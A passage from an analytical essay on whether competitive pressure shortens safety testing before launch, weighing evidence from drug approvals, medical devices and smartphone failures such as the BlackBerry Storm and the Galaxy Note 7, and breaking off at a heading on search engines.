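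Both the percentage and the total matter because, under the earlier stopping rule, the risk at launch is approximately d·V/(k·L). Here d is the weekly rate of loss, V is the value of launching now, and d·V is the money lost by delaying a week. Weak protection tends to raise d, because the profit is short-lived, but it also lowers V.

In the earlier illustration, raising d from 2% to 7% with V fixed at 1,000 cut testing to 1.1 weeks and raised the risk at launch from 6% to 22%. If weak protection also halves V, the firm tests for 4.1 weeks and the risk is about 9%. If V falls to 200, the firm tests for 8.1 weeks and the risk is below 3%, making it more careful than the original leader with no close rival. As a rough rule, weak protection makes the launch riskier only if it raises d by a larger factor than it lowers V.

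A smaller prize makes a firm more careful only if a failure would still cost it as much as before. If a failure mainly costs the firm sales of the same product, L shrinks along with V. With both at 200 and d at 7%, the firm again tests for 1.1 weeks.

Weak protection may also leave d almost unchanged. If rivals cannot start copying until the product is on sale, and then need a year, the leader will have a year to itself whether it launches in March or in June. Waiting costs it only some interest, though the product may also age a little. By contrast, a rival that is already developing its own version will launch at about the same date whatever the leader does, so each week of delay shortens the leader's time alone on the market by a week. Easy copying therefore mainly reduces what the leader can earn, while parallel development creates most of the pressure to launch early. Copying and parallel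 development overlap when knowledge leaks before launch, for example through employees who change jobs.

Even a parallel rival adds little pressure if launching first has no lasting value. If a product earns 20 a week while it is alone on the market and nothing once a rival arrives, a week's delay costs 20 whether the rival is due in 10 weeks or 50. With the same values as before for p, k and L, the firm should test for about five weeks in either case. A close rival makes testing more expensive when launching second would leave the firm permanently worse off, for instance because customers get used to the first product and do not switch.

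Weak protection also lets a firm that already has distribution and service staff wait for another firm to find out whether the product works, then copy it for perhaps two-thirds of the cost. But the follower may still hurry once it has started. According to Teece, General Electric and Technicare "rushed to market" with their versions of EMI's scanner. If several firms decide to follow at the same time, they have to race one another.

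What followers learn can also reduce the leader's profit. Magazzini and colleagues estimate that full public access to clinical-trial results would lower the value of innovative drugs by up to 14%, mostly through competition before the patents expire. Publishing test results could protect later patients from known dangers, but the firm that paid for the tests has a financial reason to keep the results private.

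The pressure to shorten testing is likely to be weakest where a firm secures its lead before testing starts, or where rivals can start copying only after the launch. It is likely to be strongest where several firms are nearly ready and the first to launch gains a large and lasting advantage. Even then, an outside body that sets the test can hold firms to a minimum standard.

Drugs, smartphones and search engines differ in these respects. Both surveys covered only manufacturing and are too old to include smartphones. The smartphone row below extends their results for computers and communications equipment, and the search row applies Teece's reasoning.

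| Product | Strength of protection | When a firm secures its lead | Who sets the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Strong, because a patent covers the molecule | Mostly before trials in people | A regulator |
| Smartphones | Fairly weak for the design, which rivals can study; stronger for brand and distribution | At launch, and often only until the next model | Mostly the maker |
| Search engines | Weak for the basic idea; stronger for hidden ranking methods, user habits and distribution | Gradually, after launch | Mostly the company |

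Drug companies have strong patents, but they also have to satisfy a regulator before launch. If a drug company that follows a rival tests carefully, that is weak evidence that patents make firms patient, because the regulator might have required the same tests even without patents. Smartphone makers and search companies have more freedom to launch early, so their choices are better evidence of how competition affects firms when nobody outside the firm can stop a launch.

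## Drugs and medical devices, where followers must pass the same tests

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States, demands evidence for the sixth drug of a type as much as for the first. Kao (2022) describes the stages of testing in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*. The company first tests the drug on cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then check its safety in people, phase 2 trials look for a benefit in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials look for a benefit in thousands of patients over a longer time. The company applies for approval only after these trials.

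### Most later drugs are runners-up

Drugs that work in the same way form a class. In the 1970s, the first drug in a new class had the market to itself for a median of 10.2 years, but by the late 1990s the median had fallen to 1.2 years. A new drug typically spends about nine years in human trials, so a company whose drug arrives 1.2 years after the leader's must have started work long before the leader's launch.

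The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development later compared 40 drug classes whose first drug was approved between 1998 and 2011. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports how far along the later drugs were in development when the first was approved.

| Stage that later drugs had reached | All classes, 1998-2011 | Newer classes, 2005-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 66% | 90% |
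| Phase 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Phase 3 | 42% | 57% |

In 73% of the newer classes, at least one competitor was already in phase 3 when the first drug won approval. Half of the second drugs in those classes followed within 2.3 years. The Tufts researcher Joseph DiMasi adds that the first drug to win approval often entered development later than others in its class. A follower may therefore have started development before the firm that won approval first.

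If such a firm's phase 3 trials are under way when the leader's results come out, it can learn little from those results, because it has already chosen its dose, patients and measures of success. Consistent with this, *Timelines of translational science* reports that the first drug in a class spent an average of 9.8 years in trials and follow-on drugs 8.9 years, about 9% less. The maturity of the underlying science mattered more. Drugs that entered trials before the relevant technology was well established took 11.5 years, and those that entered afterwards took 8.5. Public science, which leaders and followers can both use, may therefore do the most to shorten drug trials, although these averages exclude every drug that failed.

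Industry managers have also told researchers that firms increasingly aim to develop the best drug in a class and care less about being first. A firm with that strategy has less reason to hurry when a rival pulls ahead.

### Are later drugs less safe?

If followers tested less carefully than leaders, their drugs should cause more safety problems after approval. In *Post‐marketing safety‐related regulatory actions on first‐in‐class drugs*, Ikeda, Kaneko and Narukawa (2020) compared drugs that worked in a new way with all other new drugs that the FDA approved between 2003 and 2013, excluding vaccines and diagnostic agents. The outcome was a withdrawal for safety reasons or a new boxed warning, the strongest warning a US drug label can carry.

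The odds of such an action were almost the same for first-in-class drugs as for later ones (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.61). But when Ikeda and colleagues counted only problems specific to one drug, leaving out allergies and side effects shared by a whole class, the odds were about twice as high for first-in-class drugs as for later ones (odds ratio 2.06, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 3.55).

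European data weakly support the same conclusion. In *Post-approval safety issues with innovative drugs*, Mol, Arnardottir and colleagues (2013) graded 279 drugs by how innovative they were, then counted withdrawals and urgent letters warning doctors of a serious new problem.

| Level of innovation | Drugs | Drugs with a serious issue after approval | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
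| Important | 59 | 15 (25%) | 1.76 (0.82 to 3.77) |
| Moderate | 63 | 13 (21%) | 1.61 (0.76 to 3.41) |
| Modest | 34 | 8 (24%) | 1.25 (0.51 to 3.06) |
| None | 123 | 17 (14%) | 1 (comparison group) |

The hazard ratio compares how quickly a first serious issue appeared. All three intervals include 1, and Mol and colleagues conclude that more innovation was not clearly related to more risk. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a large difference, and an innovation grade only roughly indicates which drug came first.

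The economist Mary Olson studied reports of serious side effects for 310 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. She used reports from each drug's first two years on the market and adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed it. Novel drugs had more reports, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from the US health research agency AHRQ. "Novel" means that the FDA gave the drug a priority rating, which it reserves for drugs that seem to improve on existing treatments. This rating does not separate leaders from followers very well, because more than half of the later-in-class drugs in the Tufts data received one too.

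None of the three comparisons suggests that followers' drugs are more dangerous, and two weakly suggest that they are less so. This may be because followers learn from the leader but must still test for as long, rather than because they are more careful. In the earlier illustration, the follower that had learned from the leader started with half the leader's risk. If a regulator makes both test for 5.4 weeks, the leader launches at a risk of 6% and the follower at 3%. Without the rule, an unhurried follower would stop testing sooner and launch at about the same risk as the leader. Follow-on drugs spend almost as long in trials as the first in their class, so the drug industry looks more like the case where both must test for the same time.

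The outcomes in these studies also measure unexpected risks more than total harm. If a danger is already known in a drug class when a follower is approved, the follower can carry a warning from its first day on sale. That warning will not count as a later safety action, even if the follower injures as many people as the first drug in the class did. Doctors may also watch an unfamiliar kind of drug more closely and report more of the problems they see.

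### What happens when the regulator hurries

The best-known evidence on haste in the drug industry concerns the FDA. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviews, and the agency works to deadlines. It has six months to review a priority drug and originally had 12 months, later 10, for most others. The review period starts when the company submits its application, after the trials that support it. Because the deadlines apply to the regulator and not the company, they can show whether a final check gets worse when reviewers run out of time, but not whether competition makes companies test less.

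Olson found that cutting a drug's review by 10 months was associated with 12% more reports of serious side effects and 11% more reported deaths. Average review times fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990-1992 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996-2001, which would imply an increase of roughly 17% in reports of serious side effects. However, a report does not prove that the drug caused the injury, and the FDA may have sped up reviews most for drugs that very ill people take.

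In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had a 14% chance of a withdrawal or boxed warning, against 3% for others. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA could not replicate the numbers, and that one of its officials said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Carpenter rechecked the data, admitted missing four or five boxed warnings, and said the FDA's records had missed many as well. The corrected figures, in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). With so few drugs affected, a handful of missing warnings was bound to change the percentages, but the gap remained.

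A later and larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first showed that the deadlines changed the agency's behavior. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped about twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

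Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the priority rating, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They suggest, based on records of advisory committee meetings, that the damage occurs at the end of the review, when officials should be settling the label warnings and the risk management plan.

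Another team, led by Nicholas Downing, examined 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. According to Healio (2017), they found 123 safety events affecting 32% of the drugs over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications (public alerts from the FDA). In this study, "near the deadline" meant within 60 days of it, which covered 52 drugs, according to a BMJ summary. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* gives the adjusted rates.

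| Feature of the drug or its review | Rate of safety events relative to other drugs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric use | 3.78 | 1.77 to 8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Biologic (made from living cells) | 1.93 | 1.06 to 3.52 |
| Approval near the deadline | 1.90 | 1.19 to 3.05 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.87 |

Downing's team found a smaller deadline effect in a partly different set of drugs, which strengthens the case that the pattern is real. But the drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if faster reviews simply made drugs more dangerous. One explanation is that reviewers approve easy cases quickly and hold doubtful drugs until the last weeks. If so, some of the extra safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline would come from the drugs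 themselves rather than from rushed review. Neither study could fully adjust for this, because nobody recorded how worried the reviewers were.

A third pattern is that about 20% of approvals come in a December surge, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). This pattern is useful because doubts about a drug have less to do with the month of the year. Drugs approved in such surges have more reported hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, attribute this to officials finishing pending reviews to meet internal targets. Even a regulator with no competitors can rush its reviews, and compulsory tests then protect patients less.

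### The sixth statin

Cerivastatin, which Bayer sold as Baycol, is an obvious case to check for evidence that followers cut corners. It was the sixth statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, on the US market. The FDA approved it in 1997, ten years after the first statin, and Bayer withdrew it in August 2001 because it could destroy muscle tissue. By then the FDA knew of 31 deaths in the United States, 12 of them in patients who also took gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists Baycol among the drugs that the agency approved just before a deadline.

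Doctors already knew that statins occasionally damaged muscle, and that gemfibrozil made this more likely with lovastatin, the first statin, so ignorance of the class's risks cannot explain the harm. But cerivastatin turned out to be much worse than the other statins.

Haste before the launch doesn't explain the deaths well either. Many of them involved high doses, and the highest dose, 0.8 milligrams a day, didn't reach the US market until 2000. Even if Bayer or the FDA rushed in 1997, they had three more years before that dose went on sale. The drug's approval near a deadline is also weak evidence about this case, because most drugs approved near a deadline never have a serious safety problem.

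The size of drug trials is a better explanation. Suppose a drug severely damages muscle in one patient in 10,000 each year. A company that follows 3,000 patients for a year has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. Three more months would raise the chance to only 31%, and one case would hardly show that the drug was worse than its rivals. To have a 95% chance of seeing a case, the company would need to follow about 30,000 patients for a year. Trials may also leave out patients who take other medicines, and cerivastatin was most dangerous in patients who also took gemfibrozil.

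Competition may still have contributed. Atorvastatin, a stronger statin, reached the market just before cerivastatin, and Bayer's first doses lowered cholesterol by much less. A late entrant with a weaker product has a commercial reason to raise the dose. That would be pressure to match the leader's performance rather than to save time, and longer testing before the 1997 launch would not have removed it. Calling the case corner-cutting would require evidence that Bayer would have studied the drug more if it had no rivals, and the order of approvals is not evidence of that.

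### Devices, where the follower has the easier approval

A medical device firm can get approval faster by letting another firm go first. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that pioneers in high-risk devices spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in regulatory approval than follow-on entrants. These figures imply that a follower waits about 21 months and a pioneer about 28. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for early movers.

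Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* attributes the delay to regulatory uncertainty. A plausible reading is that officials reviewing the first device of a type must work out what evidence they want, and later applicants benefit from the answer. In that case, some of the leader's knowledge reaches followers through the regulator, even if the leader publishes nothing.

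The extra delay takes up 16 to 21% of the period that a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. This seems to influence small firms, as the share of firms short of money was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. A follower that gets through approval seven months faster has not necessarily tested less, since the figure covers the regulator's work and not the earlier trials. Faster approval for followers also means that a rule meant to protect patients can give firms a reason to wait rather than race to be first.

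Makers sold coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold a heart artery open, under stricter rules in the United States than in the European Union. The FDA required proof that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomized trial. In the EU, private certifiers checked only safety. Comparing the two markets can help show what firms would do under a weaker test, which studies of a single country can't. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) examined monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013.

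Doctors in Europe could choose among 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States, and got the stents sold in both markets 10 months earlier. They also knew less about the stents available to them, since researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of those sold in Europe alone, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. The published trials of FDA-approved stents had also enrolled 4.7 times as many patients. The additional patients added about nine months, or roughly $14 million at the industry's own estimate of $1.6 million a month.

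Grennan and Town tested whether makers skipped US trials because there was nothing useful to learn, by following the same stents in European hospitals. Stents that entered US trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups. As the US trials went on, European use of the tested stents rose and became steadier, while use of the other stents did neither. Doctors evidently valued the information, but without a rule requiring it, competition among dozens of products had not led most makers of the Europe-only stents to supply it.

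Hospitals learned almost nothing from ordinary use about which stents worked, because nobody systematically linked the device to what happened to the patient. Grennan and Town estimate that requiring at least six more months of testing before sale could have raised total benefits to patients, hospitals and makers in Europe by 5 to 8%. They could not distinguish the US policy from the best one in their model. The result applies to one device, and they count a longer wait as a harm to patients.

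Stricter approval rules do not make every product safer. Parker Rogers found that loosening the rules for some less dangerous types of medical device made them safer, according to the Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*. This may be because firms without a regulator's approval have less protection from lawsuits, and so bear more of the cost of failures.

### Rivals and unpublished results

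Followers can learn from a leader's trials only if they can see the results. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for drugs it approves, but companies have had more freedom to hide their failures and the trials they run after approval. A 2007 law required sponsors of most trials beyond phase 1 to post results on a public registry, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Compliance was poor at first, and only 22% of about 5,600 trials had posted results two years after they ended.

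Kao studied whether competition reduces the reporting of trial results, using trials that began between 2007 and 2019. The timing of a rival's approval is partly luck, so Kao compared reporting before and after the FDA approved a rival priority drug for the same disease. The approval lowered a trial's chance of reporting results by 13%, and firms that did report were more likely to report late. The effect was more negative for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones, which suggests a profit motive. Firms withheld results for both strong and weak projects, so they weren't only hiding bad drugs. They also became less likely to design trials that would produce information useful to rivals.

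Kao estimates that without this effect of competition, companies would have released results from another 1,374 trials. This weakens the benign explanation of why followers test for less time, because leaders seem to share least when a follower is close behind.

The painkiller Vioxx shows that the follower may be the company that withholds safety findings. Merck launched it in 1999, a few months after a similar drug, Celebrex, later owned by Pfizer. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after about 80 million patients had used it. Years earlier, the company had trial findings that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Kao writes that Merck withheld them because it feared an unfavorable comparison with Celebrex. The approval test could not prevent this because it did not oblige Merck to publicize everything it learned later.

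A US rule that took effect in 2017 broadened and clarified the duty to report trial results. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the share of phase 2 trials with results reported within two years of completion rose from 68% to 78%. The share rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones. Followers most need to know about failures, which firms had most often kept to themselves.

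The companies also slowed down after the rule. The median length of a phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of phase 1 trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Cancer trials that had run for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

Cunningham and colleagues explain this with a model in which a firm can run its trial now or wait for a rival's result. In a made-up example, a trial costs 20, a successful drug earns 100, and the chance of success is 30%, so running the trial now is worth 10 on average. A rival is testing a similar drug, with an 80% chance that the two drugs must succeed or fail together. Otherwise, their results are independent. If the rival succeeds, the firm's own chance rises to 86%, which makes its trial worth 66. If the rival fails, the firm's chance drops to 6% and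 it skips the trial. Waiting is therefore worth 30% of 66, or about 18 after a 10% discount for the delay. If the rival keeps its result secret, waiting is worth only 9, and the firm does better to start at once.

This example assumes both drugs can earn the full 100. If the second drug would earn much less, disclosure can still encourage waiting, because a firm wants to know whether its rival has already taken the market.

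The simple before-and-after comparisons could reflect rising costs or new technology. More direct evidence is that firms became less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had ended but not yet reported, though only from 2017 onwards. Firms also responded to results, becoming more likely to start a trial when more drugs with the same mechanism had succeeded and less likely when more had failed.

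Disclosure thus gave followers knowledge and a reason to wait. Their slower trials were not necessarily better tests, because a trial that takes 900 days with fewer sites may just be recruiting slowly. Slower trials also delay useful drugs. But followers slowed down instead of rushing to launch, which suggests that the pressure on them depends partly on how much they expect to learn by waiting.

### What a compulsory test removes and what it leaves

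A compulsory test prevents a firm from stopping early. In the earlier illustration, a rule that made the hurried leader test for 5.4 weeks would cut its risk at launch from 22% to 6% but reduce its expected value by about 12%. The firm will try to recover that loss by saving time elsewhere.

Some approval routes let drug companies reach the market faster. A priority rating shortens the FDA's review but doesn't change the trials. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumors, and confirm the benefit afterwards. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that took this route between 2011 and 2020. Thirty of them were not the first in their class. The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of the 52, mostly by adding ordinary warnings, and two left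 the market for safety reasons. Patients with few other options may reasonably accept that risk. Accelerated approval means that drugs don't all face the same test before sale, though the figures do not show whether followers chose this route to catch up.

Firms also partly control the size of their trials. Under a minimum standard, a company can still decide whether to enroll enough patients to find a rare side effect, and the cerivastatin arithmetic shows how much that decision matters. The stent makers mostly did what each regulator demanded. A rule that sets the number of days but not the number of patients, or the equivalent in another industry, would leave the more important choice to the firm. This also applies to proposals for compulsory AI testing.

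Follow-up after launch is harder to enforce than a test before it, because the product is already earning money. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to order new studies and change safety labels. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, examined whether safety actions then came sooner or more often. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that, for the 560 drugs reviewed, the law made no overall difference to the time before the first action, although some kinds of action came earlier.

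In Downing's sample, the median time from approval to a first safety event was 4.2 years. In the newer drug classes that Tufts studied, the second drug typically won approval 2.3 years after the first. Even a fast follower that has passed every legally required test will therefore often reach patients before the leader's hidden faults are known, which limits what its maker can learn from the leader.

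## Smartphones, where makers largely set their own tests

Phones must meet some technical standards, including one for batteries, but otherwise their makers decide how much to test. Rivals can copy most new features, which gives makers a reason to hurry.

### How features spread from phone to phone

Many features that were new to phones already existed in other products. Giachetti and Li Pira (2022), in *Catching up with the market leader*, explain that suppliers often held the patents on features like cameras and music players and licensed them to phone makers. A maker could also take a rival's phone apart and reproduce a feature with little risk of a lawsuit. Patent fights were rare until the late 2000s, which fits the low ratings managers in communications equipment gave patents. Makers also advertised new features heavily, so their rivals soon knew what to copy.

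Operating systems were harder to copy. *Hold or hurry?* (Giachetti and Balzano, 2026) tracked 156 innovations across 9,060 phones launched between 1992 and 2019, and classed only three as impossible to license, including two operating systems, Apple's iOS and BlackBerry's. Apple's also came with the App Store, which offered many programs by outside developers. A rival could fit a touchscreen to its phone, but it could not easily attract those developers. Google eased this problem in 2008 by offering phone makers its Android system free, and by 2012 more than half of the phones sold ran on it.

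Patent holders can also sue over how a product works or, if they hold a design patent, over how it looks. Giachetti and Li Pira note that Apple's lawsuits against companies that quickly imitated the iPad led many countries to ban several rival models. But in Giachetti and Balzano's data, phone makers that were more involved in patent disputes were not significantly slower to copy.

A supplier that sells the same camera to every phone maker makes copying easy. But a maker may need millions of parts by a fixed date, and copying slows down if its suppliers can't produce enough good ones in time.

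### Does fast copying pay?

*Red Queen competitive imitation in the UK mobile phone industry* (Giachetti, Lampel and Li Pira, 2017) examines phone makers' copying and sales in Britain from 1997 to 2008. The Red Queen is the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The study distinguishes between how many of its rivals' new technologies a firm adopts (scope) and how quickly it adopts them (speed).

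An early version of the analysis covered 13 makers, 566 phones and 64 technologies. It measured the scope of copying by counting the technologies a firm copied in a year, excluding any already in more than half of the phones on the market. It measured speed by comparing the time a firm took to copy each technology with the longest time any firm took. Firms that copied widely sold more phones the next year if they copied quickly and fewer if they copied slowly, but this pattern held in only one of two versions of the calculation. When a firm copied more, its rivals responded by copying more and faster, which reduced the first firm's sales.

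Giachetti and Li Pira's later study of the same market covered 28 technologies, which makers took two years on average to copy. It measured whether a copier gained market share on the firm it copied. Speed alone had only a weak effect. Makers that quickly copied the market leader, which was Nokia throughout, lost market share when the industry was changing slowly but gained it when the industry was changing quickly. A follower in a fast-moving market may therefore lose a lot of market share by waiting.

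Yet Giachetti and Balzano found that phone makers copied more slowly when the technology was most unsettled: in 1992-1997, when phones went from analog to digital, and in 2007-2011, when smartphones took over. They attribute this to uncertainty about which innovations would last. Firms that often pioneered features slowed down less.

These studies measure speed and sales, not defects or recalls. They show why a phone maker might hurry, but they don't show whether hurrying makes a phone more likely to fail.

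### The BlackBerry Storm

Research in Motion (RIM), the Canadian company later renamed BlackBerry, was known for its business phones. Apple unveiled the iPhone in 2007 with AT&T as its only US carrier, and AT&T's rival Verizon wanted a competing phone. According to Kokalitcheva (2015), RIM rushed out the touchscreen Storm under pressure from Verizon.

Accounts differ on how long the work took. Star Tribune's *Losing the Signal*, a review of Jacquie McNish and Sean Silcoff's book about BlackBerry, reports that Verizon wanted the phone in little more than a year. InformationWeek's *The Duh And Huh Of The BlackBerry Storm Launch* describes a two-year effort by the two companies. The companies missed a deadline in October 2008 because of software faults, and Verizon admitted that the phone reached the market "by the skin of their teeth". It went on sale on 21 November, a week before Black Friday,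 the busiest US shopping day of the year.

ABC News' *Cell Phone Bugs and Glitches* reports that people close to the project told *The Wall Street Journal* the company had known about the bugs and overlooked them to get the phone out. Jim Balsillie, then RIM's co-chief executive, called such bugs part of the "new reality" for phone makers. According to BGR's summary of McNish and Silcoff's book, RIM knew of major problems but thought a flawed phone was better than none. RIM issued a software fix in December, but according to ABC News' *It's Official*, many users were still unhappy. Some of their complaints were about the design, such as the lack of a full keyboard when they held the phone upright. More testing might have shown that buyers disliked this, but fixing it would have meant changing the product.

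The return rate is disputed. BGR's *Verizon BlackBerry Storm Return Rate* (2008) cites sources who put it at 35 to 50% in some areas. Verizon publicly said it was below 10%. But in the book, excerpted by Smith School of Business, Verizon's marketing chief tells Balsillie that virtually all of the first million or so Storms needed replacing, and that customers were returning many of the replacements too.

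Gizmodo Australia rejects the popular claim that every buyer returned the phone, noting that RIM went on to make a second and a third Storm. Verizon may have counted only customers who gave up on the phone, not those who exchanged a faulty one, which would reconcile the figures, but this is a guess. Verizon also had reasons to give a low figure in public, while it was selling the phone, and a high one in private, when it was asking RIM for close to $500 million.

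Verizon had to accept an arrangement other than simple payment from RIM because, according to PhoneArena, it had agreed to buy the phones whatever happened. Verizon, which had pushed for an early launch, therefore bore some of the cost of the failure.

RIM was an established smartphone maker, but it was a follower in touchscreen phones for ordinary consumers. The iPhone had been on sale for more than a year, so RIM could study what buyers liked about it. Studying the iPhone was less useful for finding the Storm's faults, because RIM had written its own software and chosen a clickable screen unlike Apple's. The Storm also came out in the second of the two periods when phone makers generally copied more slowly.

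The missed deadline and the reports of known bugs date from the months around the launch, so the evidence of haste does not depend on hindsight. This was probably corner-cutting, though mainly on quality, since the reported harm was frustration, not injury. It is less clear that a later launch would have saved the product. Balsillie said in 2015 that BlackBerry never had a chance against the iPhone, but he was speaking in hindsight and had a reputation to protect.

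### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung launched the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, shortly before Apple launched the iPhone 7. On 2 September, Samsung recalled 2.5 million of the phones because some had caught fire, according to International Business Times' *Samsung Battery Update*. Some of the replacements, which had batteries from a different supplier, also caught fire, and Samsung recalled them in October. It stopped sales worldwide on 10 October and announced the end of production the next day, according to Fortune (2016). MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017) puts the losses at more than $2 billion.

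Samsung assigned 700 engineers to the investigation, and they tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. Three outside companies, UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, ran their own inquiries. The following January, Samsung (2017) announced that batteries from both suppliers had short-circuited, for different reasons, and that the phone's design was not to blame. In the second supplier's batteries, rough edges left by welding had pierced the insulation and let the positive and negative parts touch, according to The Independent. Some of these batteries also lacked insulating tape.

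Phone batteries sold in the United States must pass tests at a laboratory approved by CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group. Electronic Design's *Samsung tested batteries in house, Note 7 banned from U.S. commercial aircraft* (2016) explains that the standard covers a battery's construction, packaging and charging controls. Apple and other makers used independent laboratories, and only Samsung used its own. 9to5Google reports that CTIA audits such laboratories to check that staff are qualified and free from undue influence by the manufacturer. Samsung's laboratory found no problem with either the original Note 7 phones or the replacements.

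Self-testing creates a conflict of interest, but it does not show that Samsung rushed the Galaxy Note 7. The company had tested its own batteries since 2009, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries in its own lab*, so self-testing alone cannot explain why the Note 7 failed when earlier phones had not. An independent laboratory applying the same standard might also have missed the faults.

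According to *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*, an X-ray would have revealed the fault in the first battery, and taking the second battery apart would have revealed its fault, but Samsung's quality checks included neither step. Samsung then introduced an eight-point battery check that includes both. It also set up an advisory group on batteries and added further safety measures to its phones.

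If only a tiny share of the phones caught fire, running the old tests for longer might not have helped much, for the same reason that drug trials miss rare side effects. An X-ray can reveal a badly made battery before it burns, so a maker that knows what to look for can find the defect with far fewer phones and in much less time.

AnandTech's *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* (2017) reports that, according to Samsung, the new procedures would not significantly affect the release date of its next major phone, the Galaxy S8. If that is right, Samsung could probably have run these checks on the Note 7 without much delay. It may have left them out because it did not expect such faults rather than because it was short of time. But Samsung was trying to win back customers, so it had good reason to play down any delay.

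The claim that Samsung rushed the original launch is poorly documented. MacRumors (2017) mentions rumors that the company had pushed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines so it could beat the iPhone 7. Haste is better documented for the replacements. MPR News reports that Samsung blamed the battery problems partly on the rush to replace the first phones. If so, Samsung was hurrying to fix a failure as well as to compete with Apple, and the replacements needed as much testing as the originals.

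Samsung was the market leader in this case, not a follower. It sold more phones than any other company from 2012 to 2019, and it released the Note 7 before the iPhone it was meant to beat. If the rumors are true, Samsung feared that Apple would get to market first.

Other phone makers wanted to learn from the failure. Consumerist's *Samsung Did Test Galaxy Note 7 Batteries Before Selling Phones* (2016) quotes one battery expert who wanted Samsung to release details quickly so that everyone else could check their own tests. Another thought manufacturers kept testing in-house to protect trade secrets. Samsung eventually explained the faults publicly and said it would share its eight-point plan with standards organizations. By then the fires had made secrecy much less valuable, and the company needed to repair its reputation.

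### Returns and recalls as a penalty

The Storm, the Note 7 and the studies of copying are weak evidence that haste makes phones less safe in general. Two famous failures don't show how often hurried launches go wrong, because hurried phones that worked well attracted no such attention. A fair test would compare return and recall rates for phones with short and long development times, across every launch by many makers. It would also have to account for new designs, which may take longer to develop and fail more often.

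There is better reason to think that recalls hurt makers that test too little. The burning phones were easy to trace to Samsung within weeks of the launch, and the company lost its main new product just as Apple launched its own.

The threat of a recall still did not prevent the Note 7 fires. Such a threat gives a company a reason to look for faults but does not help it find them. The penalty may have had more effect afterwards, when Samsung knew what had gone wrong and could add the right tests.

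Another weakness is that a phone maker may not bear the whole cost of launching too early. Under the Storm contract, RIM could collect payment for the phones even if customers returned them. Verizon bore part of the cost and could respond by buying fewer phones from RIM in future, but that penalty is slower and less certain than a refund.

A recall bill also deters less when harm appears late. Suppose a fault would cost its maker $2 billion if anyone traced it back, but there is only a one-in-four chance of that because most owners will have replaced their phones by then. The expected penalty is $500 million, although the harm to customers is no smaller. In the earlier illustration, cutting the firm's loss from a failure by three-quarters reduces an unhurried leader's testing from 5.4 weeks to less than half a week.

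The pressure on makers is even weaker when the victims are not their customers. A burning phone on an aircraft endangers passengers who never bought it, and US authorities banned the Note 7 from flights even when it was switched off. They could act because the danger was visible and everyone knew which phone was responsible. If a security flaw let criminals steal the personal details of a phone owner's contacts, those contacts might suffer fraud years later. They would have no phone to return, and they would not know whom to sue because they could not tell which device had leaked their information.

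## Search engines, where late entry and hurried entry had different results

People who get a bad answer from a search engine have no product to return and usually no payment to recover. They can only switch to a rival, so how much a faulty launch hurts the company depends largely on whether they switch.

### How Google won from behind

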